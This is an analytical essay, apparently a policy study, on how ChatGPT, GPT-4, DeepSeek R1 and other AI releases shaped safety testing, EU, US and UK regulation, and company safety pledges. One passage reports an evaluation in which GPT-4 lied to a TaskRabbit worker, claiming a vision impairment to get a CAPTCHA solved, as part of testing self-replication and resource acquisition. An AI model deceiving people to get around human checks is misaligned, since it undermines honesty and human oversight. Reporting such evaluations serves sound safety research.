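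In the same post, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. It published a policy of this kind in September 2023.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4 is the clearest case of a developer not rushing in response to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that the model finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI therefore had between six and a half and seven and a half months to test and change the model, including at least three months before ChatGPT came out. Starting in August, it brought in more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and disinformation to look for dangerous behaviour. Their findings led OpenAI to train later versions to refuse many requests that an early version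 would help with, such as planning attacks or finding sellers of illegal goods.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers and acquire money and other resources without human help. In one task, the model asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that screens out automated users. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. The Center found that the versions it tested could not replicate on their own, but it did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI said that the Center would need to test the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgement, and then released the model without that test. OpenAI ran its own adversarial test of the launch version on 10 March, four days before the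 release.

OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4, but towards the end it seems to have been working to a deadline. The release date probably moved little or not at all, since the New York Times reported that OpenAI had originally planned to release the model in early 2023, and it launched in mid-March. Microsoft had also released an early version to Bing's users 35 days before OpenAI's launch, while OpenAI was still working on the model.

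OpenAI asked expert forecasters how to release GPT-4 without speeding up the AI race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would help, but OpenAI did not wait the extra six months.

GPT-4 and Claude came out on the same day that Google announced AI features for its office software and access to another of its models. None of the three companies could have prepared its launch that morning in response to the others. They may have heard rumours, or the timing may be a coincidence in a month full of launches. Either way, the zero-day lags between these launches are not evidence of influence.

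### The letter for a six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If the developers did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and that outside auditors check compliance.

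The letter also called for longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of powerful AI systems and large stocks of computing power, labels for AI-generated content, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, though the organisers had to remove some fake signatures in the first days.

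No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This was part of what the signatories wanted, but OpenAI had only just finished GPT-4 and gave no sign of having changed its plans. Google said on 10 May that it was training Gemini, which it later described as equal to or better than GPT-4. Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, two weeks before the letter's date. No developer released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 before the six months ran out in September, but this doesn't show that the letter worked, because the signatories wanted to stop training and it continued.

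Kingdon's three streams help to explain the failure. The public and officials were paying attention to the problem, but the proposal was not ready. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4" in a way that an inspector could check before training finished, and no agency could find out who was training what. The signatories gave the developers days or weeks to agree on arrangements that would normally take years to negotiate. In the political stream, no minister or influential legislator tried to build a majority for a moratorium.

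Developers also had little incentive to stop, because one that stopped alone would lose ground and none could confirm that the others had stopped. Critics objected to the pause for different reasons. Bill Gates said he did not understand who would stop and whether every country would agree. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study present-day harms objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers while companies were already exploiting workers and copying artists' work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long written about the dangers of AI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

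The letter's longer-term proposals were more successful. Within two years, governments had adopted reporting rules based on computing power, founded public institutes to test models, and required labels on some AI-generated content. The letter was only partly responsible, because researchers and officials had proposed most of these measures earlier. This fits Kingdon's account, which would lead us to expect the older, more developed ideas to succeed and the new one to fail.

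### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy was the first Western country to block ChatGPT. Its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, did not tell people about it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI cut off access from Italy the next day.

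The order came 120 days after ChatGPT's release but only 10 days after a more specific shock, a software fault on 20 March that showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante mentioned this breach in announcing its decision. It could act in days because it did not need a new law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since 2018, and the Garante had used it on 2 February 2023 to issue a similar order against Replika, a virtual companion chatbot.

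Italy was the only EU member state to block ChatGPT, although the same regulation applied throughout the EU and the breach was not limited to Italy. Several other member states opened inquiries, and in April the European authorities set up a joint task force. The breach probably brought Italy's decision forward, but Italy differed from its neighbours because its regulator was already willing to stop a chatbot first and negotiate afterwards.

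The Garante published its conditions on 12 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and ask users in Italy to confirm their age. It made enough of these changes for access to return on 28 April, 28 days after the block began. Some of the changes stayed in place afterwards, including a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data. The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

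### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants. A model that can write poems, screen job applications and produce computer code does not fit easily into this scheme, because its developer may not know how customers will use it. EU governments noticed this problem before ChatGPT's release. Slovenia, which chaired the Council of the EU in late 2021, added a provision to the draft that mainly exempted general-purpose AI. France, the next chair, proposed duties for it in May 2022.

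The Council, in which the national governments sit, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. This is a good example of a misleading lag. ChatGPT cannot have influenced the text, because national ambassadors had already agreed on it on 18 November.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, 196 days after ChatGPT's release, when the chatbot routinely came up in discussions of the bill. Readers can compare the two texts unusually directly to see the bill's content before and after the shock.

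| | Council text, December 2022 | Parliament text, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | General-purpose AI systems that customers may use for high-risk purposes | Foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks |
| Main duties | The high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would adapt in a later act | Direct duties to reduce risks, check training data, test the model, document it and register it |
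| Way out | The developer can exclude all high-risk uses in its instructions | None based on the intended use |
| Chatbots and image generators | No separate duties | Say that content comes from AI, guard against illegal content, and publish a summary of copyrighted training data |

The Council would have given the Commission up to 18 months after the Act came into force to work out the details. The Parliament instead wrote the duties into the law and applied them to the model itself, however it was used. The Parliament's provisions on generated content and copyright dealt with complaints that had become prominent since ChatGPT. General-purpose AI was already on the EU's agenda before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT very probably changed what the EU decided to do about it.

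ChatGPT's release did not obviously make the EU legislate faster. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The dispute almost stopped the negotiations. The Parliament and the Council reached a compromise on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, 373 days after ChatGPT's release. It requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, respect copyright law and summarise their training data, with lighter duties for some free and open models. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that only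 the largest models of 2023 had reached.

### The American executive order and the Bletchley summit

At a much-publicised hearing in the US Congress on 16 May 2023, Altman asked for a licensing system for the most capable models. AI had reached Congress's agenda within six months of ChatGPT's release, but Congress did not pass a licensing law.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which did not need approval from Congress, on 30 October 2023. The order required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president collect information from industry. No publicly known model had reached the general threshold,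 so the rule applied to future models and did not delay any release in 2023.

Much of the rest of the order grew out of work that began before ChatGPT. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and in 2020 Congress had told the national standards agency to write a guide to managing AI risks, which the agency finished in January 2023. The reporting duties look newer, since they built on voluntary promises about testing and security that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had made at the White House in July 2023.

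Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which an AI system is the villain. The film would count as a focusing event only under Kingdon's broad definition. A summit at Bletchley Park in England probably had more effect on the date of the order. Biden signed it two days before governments and companies met there, and Vice President Kamala Harris was to represent the United States.

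The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before it met, and six did so in the last week of October. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Several leading developers also agreed, without legal obligation, to let governments test new models before release. The summit's fixed date seems to have led to these documents more directly than the release of ChatGPT eleven months earlier.

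Britain and the United States both used the occasion to announce public AI safety institutes that would test models and study their risks. Britain's grew out of an existing task force, while the American one was new and belonged to the standards agency.

### Money and computing power for safety

The British government had announced the task force on 24 April 2023, 145 days after ChatGPT's release, with an initial £100 million. It had already mentioned such a group in a defence and foreign policy review in March. At first ministers wanted the task force to build up British capabilities in large models as well as make the models safe. Its emphasis changed in June, when Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had published an essay in April calling for a slower race towards highly capable AI. He recruited AI researchers from companies and universities, and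 by November the group was testing models. Hogarth is a good example of a policy entrepreneur, because he had an argument ready when the government was looking for someone to run a new body.

The £100 million is clearer evidence of an effect than most of the year's announcements, because it was new public money for a purpose that had no comparable budget before ChatGPT. But it initially covered more than safety testing, so not all of it counts as safety investment from April.

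OpenAI made its largest safety pledge on 5 July 2023, when it announced a team for "superalignment", its term for keeping humans in control of AI systems much more intelligent than they are. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran its alignment research, would lead the team. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

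The pledge was smaller than the headline figure suggests because it applied only to the computing power that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023. If OpenAI's total had doubled every year, 20 per cent of the 2023 amount would have been 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. OpenAI also did not say how quickly it would hand over the computing power, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping its promise.

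OpenAI had also published the research plan's main idea, using AI systems to help align more capable ones, in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT's success then brought more money, computing power and public scrutiny, which may explain the size and publicity of the pledge. No document shows that OpenAI would have given the team less without them.

### How long the measures lasted

| Measure | Start | Days after ChatGPT | Duration |
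|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | 31 March 2023 | 121 | 28 days |
| OpenAI's superalignment team | 5 July 2023 | 217 | 317 days |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 334 | 448 days |
| US AI Safety Institute, under that name | 1 November 2023 | 336 | 580 days |
| UK AI Safety Institute, under that name | 2 November 2023 | 337 | 470 days |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 976 | Still in force in late 2026 |

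The superalignment team lasted less than a year of its planned four. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and on 17 May the press reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20 per cent. Leike had just left in a dispute, but his complaint agrees with those accounts. OpenAI continued to do alignment research, but it no longer had a separate team for it and, as far as anyone outside can tell, it dropped the pledge of computing power.

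After winning the 2024 election, Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, as the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised. The Commerce Department had proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them. Biden had been able to act quickly because he did not need Congress to issue the order, but Trump did not need Congress to revoke it either. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks and the competitiveness of American companies.

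Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute kept its staff and went on testing frontier models, many of which it had already examined for those dangers. The change narrowed and rejustified the institute's work more than it reversed it. It also suited the government, which was trying to stay close to the Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed worries about AI safety at a summit in Paris three days earlier.

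The EU took the longest to act, and its measure has lasted best. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for new general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission could not fine developers under the Act until 2 August 2026, by which time governments were reacting to a new set of incidents. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If anyone still offers GPT-4 or its contemporaries then, the deadline will fall more than four years after those models were released.

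## DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3 and launches attributed to rivals

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer little known outside the industry, released a model called R1 as a free download. OpenAI launched two products within the next two weeks, and many reporters described them as a response to R1. These launches are a better test of whether a rival's release prompted a launch than those of 2023, because OpenAI had given a rough launch date for one of the products a month before R1 came out.

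R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) claimed R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from the previous autumn. R1 is also open-weight, meaning DeepSeek published its trained parameters so that others could run, modify and sell the model.

### January and February 2025, day by day

| Date | Event | Days from R1's release |
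|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI previews two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini | −31 |
| 17 January 2025 | Altman announces that o3-mini is final and will ship in about two weeks | −3 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | 0 |
| 23 January | Altman promises o3-mini to free users | 3 |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in value; Altman promises to bring releases forward | 7 |
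| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | 11 |
| 2 February | OpenAI releases deep research to its $200-a-month subscribers | 13 |
| 7 February | The press reports that o3-mini now shows more of its reasoning | 18 |
| 25 February | OpenAI opens deep research to its $20-a-month subscribers | 36 |

Investors took a week to react to R1. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, fell 17 per cent, the largest one-day loss of value for a company in American history. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. But the cost figure that alarmed them dated from late December, when DeepSeek said it had built an earlier model in two months for less than $6 million, using chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. The new development was that DeepSeek's app had just overtaken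 ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

That evening, in a post quoted by The Hill, Altman called R1 "an impressive model" and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which looked like the first of these. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its o3-mini reasoning model generally available* (2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI had brought the date forward because of R1.

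DeepSeek R1 probably had little effect on when OpenAI released o3-mini, because the release matched OpenAI's earlier plan. In December, Quartz reported that Altman intended to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly after. On 17 January he thanked the outside researchers who had tested o3-mini for safety and wrote that OpenAI had finalised a version and was "planning to ship in ~a couple of weeks", as Windows Central's *"It's very good": Sam Altman says OpenAI will launch o3 mini* reported. o3-mini came out two weeks later, on 31 January. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* made the same point about the earlier plan just before the launch.

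Wired's report could still be right if OpenAI had privately chosen a day in early February for o3-mini's launch. In that case, R1 brought the launch forward by a few days at most, although o3-mini came out 11 days after R1. R1 cannot have shortened the outside safety testing, which ended three days before DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI published o3-mini's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, on the day of the launch.

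By contrast, Altman cancelled the full o3 as a separate product in February, then changed his mind in April. OpenAI released it on 16 April, 75 days after o3-mini. Other considerations outweighed any pressure R1 put on OpenAI to release its best model sooner.

Deep research is a stronger candidate for a release whose date moved. The tool searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. Techzine presented it as OpenAI's answer to DeepSeek. OpenAI cannot have built it in the 13 days after R1's release, since it had to train a version of o3 on difficult browsing tasks. But it had not announced a launch date, so it could have launched the tool early. Google had also released a product with the same name and purpose in December, which was a closer rival than R1.

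OpenAI's documentation suggests some haste. *Introducing deep research* (2025) originally promised "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks but did not describe the testing already done. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research until a few months earlier, complained that there was no system card or even a brief discussion of attempts to make the model misbehave. *We’re in Deep Research*, a commentary that quotes him, called this contrary to the spirit of developers' voluntary commitments to governments. The next day OpenAI added a paragraph saying that it had tested the model rigorously and rated it a medium risk.

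OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) appeared 23 days after the tool's launch. OpenAI used the interval for more human and automated testing, and until then it offered the tool only on its most expensive subscription. It had warned that the tool needed a lot of computing power, so cost may explain the limited release just as well as caution. There is no evidence that OpenAI skipped a test because of R1, but it released the product to customers before giving outsiders the means to judge its safety.

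### What R1 did change at OpenAI

R1 had a clearer effect on the terms of OpenAI's releases than on their dates. The best evidence is a change in how much of a model's reasoning users could see. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason, while R1 displayed its reasoning in full. On 31 January a Reddit user asked whether OpenAI would do the same, and Altman promised a much more detailed version soon, with "credit to r1 for updating us" (Sherrer, 2025, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*). Within a week OpenAI gave o3-mini a fuller display, though it was still an edited version of the raw text. *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025) also linked this change to R1. Altman had little to gain by crediting a competitor, and the change came quickly, so this is about as strong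 as evidence of influence gets without internal documents.

It is less certain why OpenAI gave free users access to o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) described it as the first reasoning model that ChatGPT's free users could try. Altman had announced the free access on 23 January (TechRadar, *ChatGPT o3-mini will be free for all*), four days before the market fall, so the fall cannot be the reason. R1 may have prompted the decision, since anyone could already use it for free. But OpenAI had designed o3-mini to be cheap to run, and may have planned to offer it for free all along.

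It is also doubtful that OpenAI set o3-mini's price in response to R1. OpenAI charged software developers $4.40 for every million tokens (word fragments) that o3-mini produced, compared with $12 for its predecessor, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1. OpenAI would have cut the price further if it had been determined to match DeepSeek, and it had been promoting o3-mini's low cost since December.

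OpenAI's open-weight models took much longer. In the same Reddit session, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the company's highest priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) also quotes his reply that OpenAI would keep "less of a lead" than in previous years. At the end of March he announced an open-weight model for the coming months. He postponed it in June and again in July, the second time to run more safety tests, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. OpenAI released two models under the name gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, 197 days after R1.

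These were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since 2019, so R1 probably changed the company's decision. Meta and France's Mistral had been publishing strong open-weight models since 2023 without drawing the same response. The July delay also shows that a project begun under competitive pressure can still get more safety investment. OpenAI's researchers trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They found that it added little to what rivals' open-weight models could already do. This comparison made OpenAI's release look safer and contributed to the decision to go ahead.

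### Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and the model beat OpenAI's on many widely followed tests. On 1 December, 13 days later, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. He started daily calls between the teams responsible and encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to those teams.

Gemini 3 made an existing effort at OpenAI more urgent. PPC Land reported that OpenAI used three levels of urgency (yellow, orange and red) and had already declared a code orange over ChatGPT. Gemini's monthly users had also grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 was released.

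The Information first revealed the memo, according to Invezz's *OpenAI raises ‘code-red’* (2025). The AI Track's *Sam Altman Declares “Code Red” as OpenAI Confronts Rising Pressure* lists the work Altman put off as advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. No safety project appears in these accounts. The delay to advertising was short, though its exact length is unknown because OpenAI had never published an original date. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, 70 days after the memo. Fortune (2025) reported that the code red was to last eight weeks.

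OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 and 10 days after the memo. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes a press report from the week before the release. According to the report, OpenAI had originally planned to launch later in December but moved the date up to 9 December because of competitive pressure. The reporter relied on an unnamed source, and OpenAI did not answer his questions before he published.

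Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, reported that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, denied at the launch that the model was a direct result of the code red. She must be right that OpenAI did not build it in ten days, but the code red could still have changed the release date. If the unnamed source was correct, the original date was also in December, so the release moved by less than three weeks. The Wall Street Journal also reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. That supports the view that the launch was hurried, although the dispute was about the model's quality and not specifically its safety.

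OpenAI's pace fits this account. It released GPT-5.1 97 days after GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 only 29 days after GPT-5.1. This doesn't prove that Google caused the change, because several developers were releasing models quickly that autumn. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3, too soon for a reaction to explain much more than the choice of day. GPT-5.2 probably came out somewhat early because of Google. The evidence for a shift is better than it is for o3-mini, because OpenAI seems to have abandoned a reported private date in December, whereas it kept its public date in January.

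### Less time for testing

The best-documented case of a rival's schedule shortening safety testing predates both DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3. OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date first and that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week. One employee told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that the testers had nine days, and that they worked 20-hour days without time to check their results. It attributed the date to executives' wish to upstage Google.

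OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. But a member of the group that ran the tests admitted to the Post that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI also held back the new voice feature and in June postponed it by another month, partly to improve how the model refused certain content. It therefore hurried the announcement and the text model more than the riskier voice feature.

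The Journal's sources also said that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The system card, which OpenAI published 87 days after the launch, rated the persuasiveness of the model's text just inside the medium-risk band. A longer test might not have changed the decision, because OpenAI's rules permitted the release of medium-risk models, but it would have given the company the right result before it decided.

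However, Google's conference was not an external shock, because Google holds it every spring and had announced the date in March. A predictable date can shorten testing as much as a surprise can, and a developer has more opportunity to plan for it.

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that staff and outside groups had days to test new models, down from months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure in general and did not name a particular launch.

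OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, answered that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI said that automated tests had sped up the process and that it tested most thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation may well account for part of the reduction in testing time, and a later model may also need less time if testers already know its predecessor. But neither automation nor familiarity helps with a danger that nobody has thought to write a test for.

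Outside testers had varying amounts of time with models before release. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help, had early versions of o3 for three weeks before its release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one developer said the longest continuous access it had given an outside tester before a release was more than three weeks, and another said more than two. These figures are self-reported maximums, so they are consistent with some testers having had only days.

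No published study appears to have measured whether frontier releases cluster around rivals' launches more than chance would predict, or how testing time has changed across developers. The existing figures measure different things. GPT-4's six months or more ran from the end of training to release, GPT-4o's week covered one set of tests, and METR's three weeks were one organisation's access. Together they support the claim that OpenAI's testing periods shrank between 2023 and 2025, but they do not show how much of the reduction was due to competition from rivals.

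### The competitor clause

The day before it released o3, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for which safeguards a model needs before release. The rules cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates a capability *High* if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and *Critical* if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

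The new version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its safeguards in that area if it

- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

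The reasoning is about marginal risk. If a rival publishes an open-weight model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, anyone who wants that help can get it, so strict controls on OpenAI's model inconvenience honest biologists and prevent little harm. The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is easier to use or more reliable, because it would then help people whom the rival's model had not. OpenAI would judge this itself, when it had a commercial reason to see little difference between the models.

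The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, in which each company cites the others' weak safeguards to justify weakening its own. But if the rival has no safeguards, as with an open-weight model whose users can train its refusals away, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still be more careful than the rival. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

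The clause made a rival's release, previously an informal pressure, a stated ground for changing safety rules. The idea predated R1, since Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 already contained a footnote with much the same exception. R1 came out 85 days before OpenAI's clause and showed how quickly an open-weight competitor could catch up, which may have made the scenario more vivid to OpenAI. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

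### Governments and DeepSeek

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. His AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI safety. Trump had rescinded it on the day R1 was released, a week before most politicians had heard of the model, so the shock changed only the justification for the decision.

Restrictions on DeepSeek itself came quickly. Italy's data protection authority, which had stopped ChatGPT in 2023, ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italians' data, after the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. Texas and Taiwan barred the app from government devices the next day, and Australia followed on 4 February. South Korea's privacy regulator got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads there on 15 February. They resumed 72 days later, on 28 April, after the company changed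 how it handled users' data.

R1 explains the dates of these measures because it brought DeepSeek millions of foreign users. DeepSeek had stored its users' data in China before January as well. The measures had precedents. Texas and Australia had already banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from government devices, and Italy used the same regulation it had used against ChatGPT.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China after the United States banned the export of more powerful chips in October 2023. On 9 April 2025, 79 days after R1's release, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 there. The official reason was the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia warned that the requirement could cost it $5.5 billion.

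R1 strengthened the case for restricting the H20. The chip is poorly suited to training large models but good at running them, and reasoning models need a lot of computing power to run. Chinese companies ordered more H20s after R1 became popular, and members of Congress from both parties asked for a ban within days of the market fall. But Biden administration officials had already discussed restricting the chip, and the new administration was considering it by 29 January. The rule also took effect in the week in April when the United States and China were raising tariffs on each other to more than 100 per cent. R1 probably moved an existing proposal up the agenda, but the trade dispute explains the timing that week at least as well.

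The reversal also suggests that worry about DeepSeek was not the main reason for the rule. On 14 July, 96 days after the notice, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, connected the decision to a deal over China's exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Chinese developers had not become less capable in the meantime, and R1's successors were still improving, so worry about DeepSeek would have been a reason to keep the rule.

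Three weeks after R1's release, governments met in Paris for the successor to the Bletchley summit. Vance told them he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. President Macron promoted €109 billion of planned private investment in France, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain did not sign. Britain complained that the text did too little about national security and global governance.

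Many delegates were thinking about DeepSeek, since it suggested that a developer without an American-sized budget could compete. But it came too late to set the summit's direction. France had chosen the name "AI Action Summit", without the word "safety", by May 2024. A report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had made competitiveness the main theme of EU economic policy that September, and Trump had won the presidency in November on a platform that opposed Biden's AI rules.

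## Teenage users' deaths and Grok's sexualised images

Unlike R1 and Gemini 3, which threatened OpenAI's business, other shocks of the same period had identifiable victims. Two American families sued AI companies over the suicides of their teenage sons, and around New Year 2026 people used Elon Musk's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Companies and governments responded by restricting what the products could do and who could use them, but companies continued to train new models.

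### Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where users create fictional personalities and chat with them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024. She says she learned only after his death that he had been in a romantic and sexual relationship with one of the chatbots, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*.

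Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). Their lawyers also say they will prove that OpenAI rushed the product, GPT-4o, to market (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). OpenAI's staff had compressed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week.

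As of March 2026, no court had ruled in either case on whether a chatbot caused a death. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case let most of her claims proceed and rejected the argument that the American constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026), on terms they did not disclose. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It told the court in November 2025 that he had misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

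On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it promised parental controls. A week later it said the controls would arrive within the month, and it launched them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit (OpenAI, *Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, switch off some features and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of serious distress.

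The lawsuit probably brought these controls forward, though nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. OpenAI had not announced parental controls before the suit. But it had been working on other safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Will Add Parental Controls to ChatGPT This Month* noted, and had added break reminders in early August, so some of the design work may have predated the suit.

Character.AI took much longer to make its largest change. Within a day of Garcia's suit, it publicised a pop-up that directs users to a suicide hotline and promised stricter filters for minors. It announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s only on 29 October 2025, 372 days after the suit. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then reduced the allowance until the ban took full effect on 25 November.

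More families had sued in the meantime, and on 28 October two US senators had introduced a bill to bar minors from companion chatbots. A year of lawsuits and the growing threat of legislation probably persuaded Character.AI to adopt its policy, since it could hardly have designed one overnight in response to the bill. That explanation fits the finding that windows tend to open after several similar events. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

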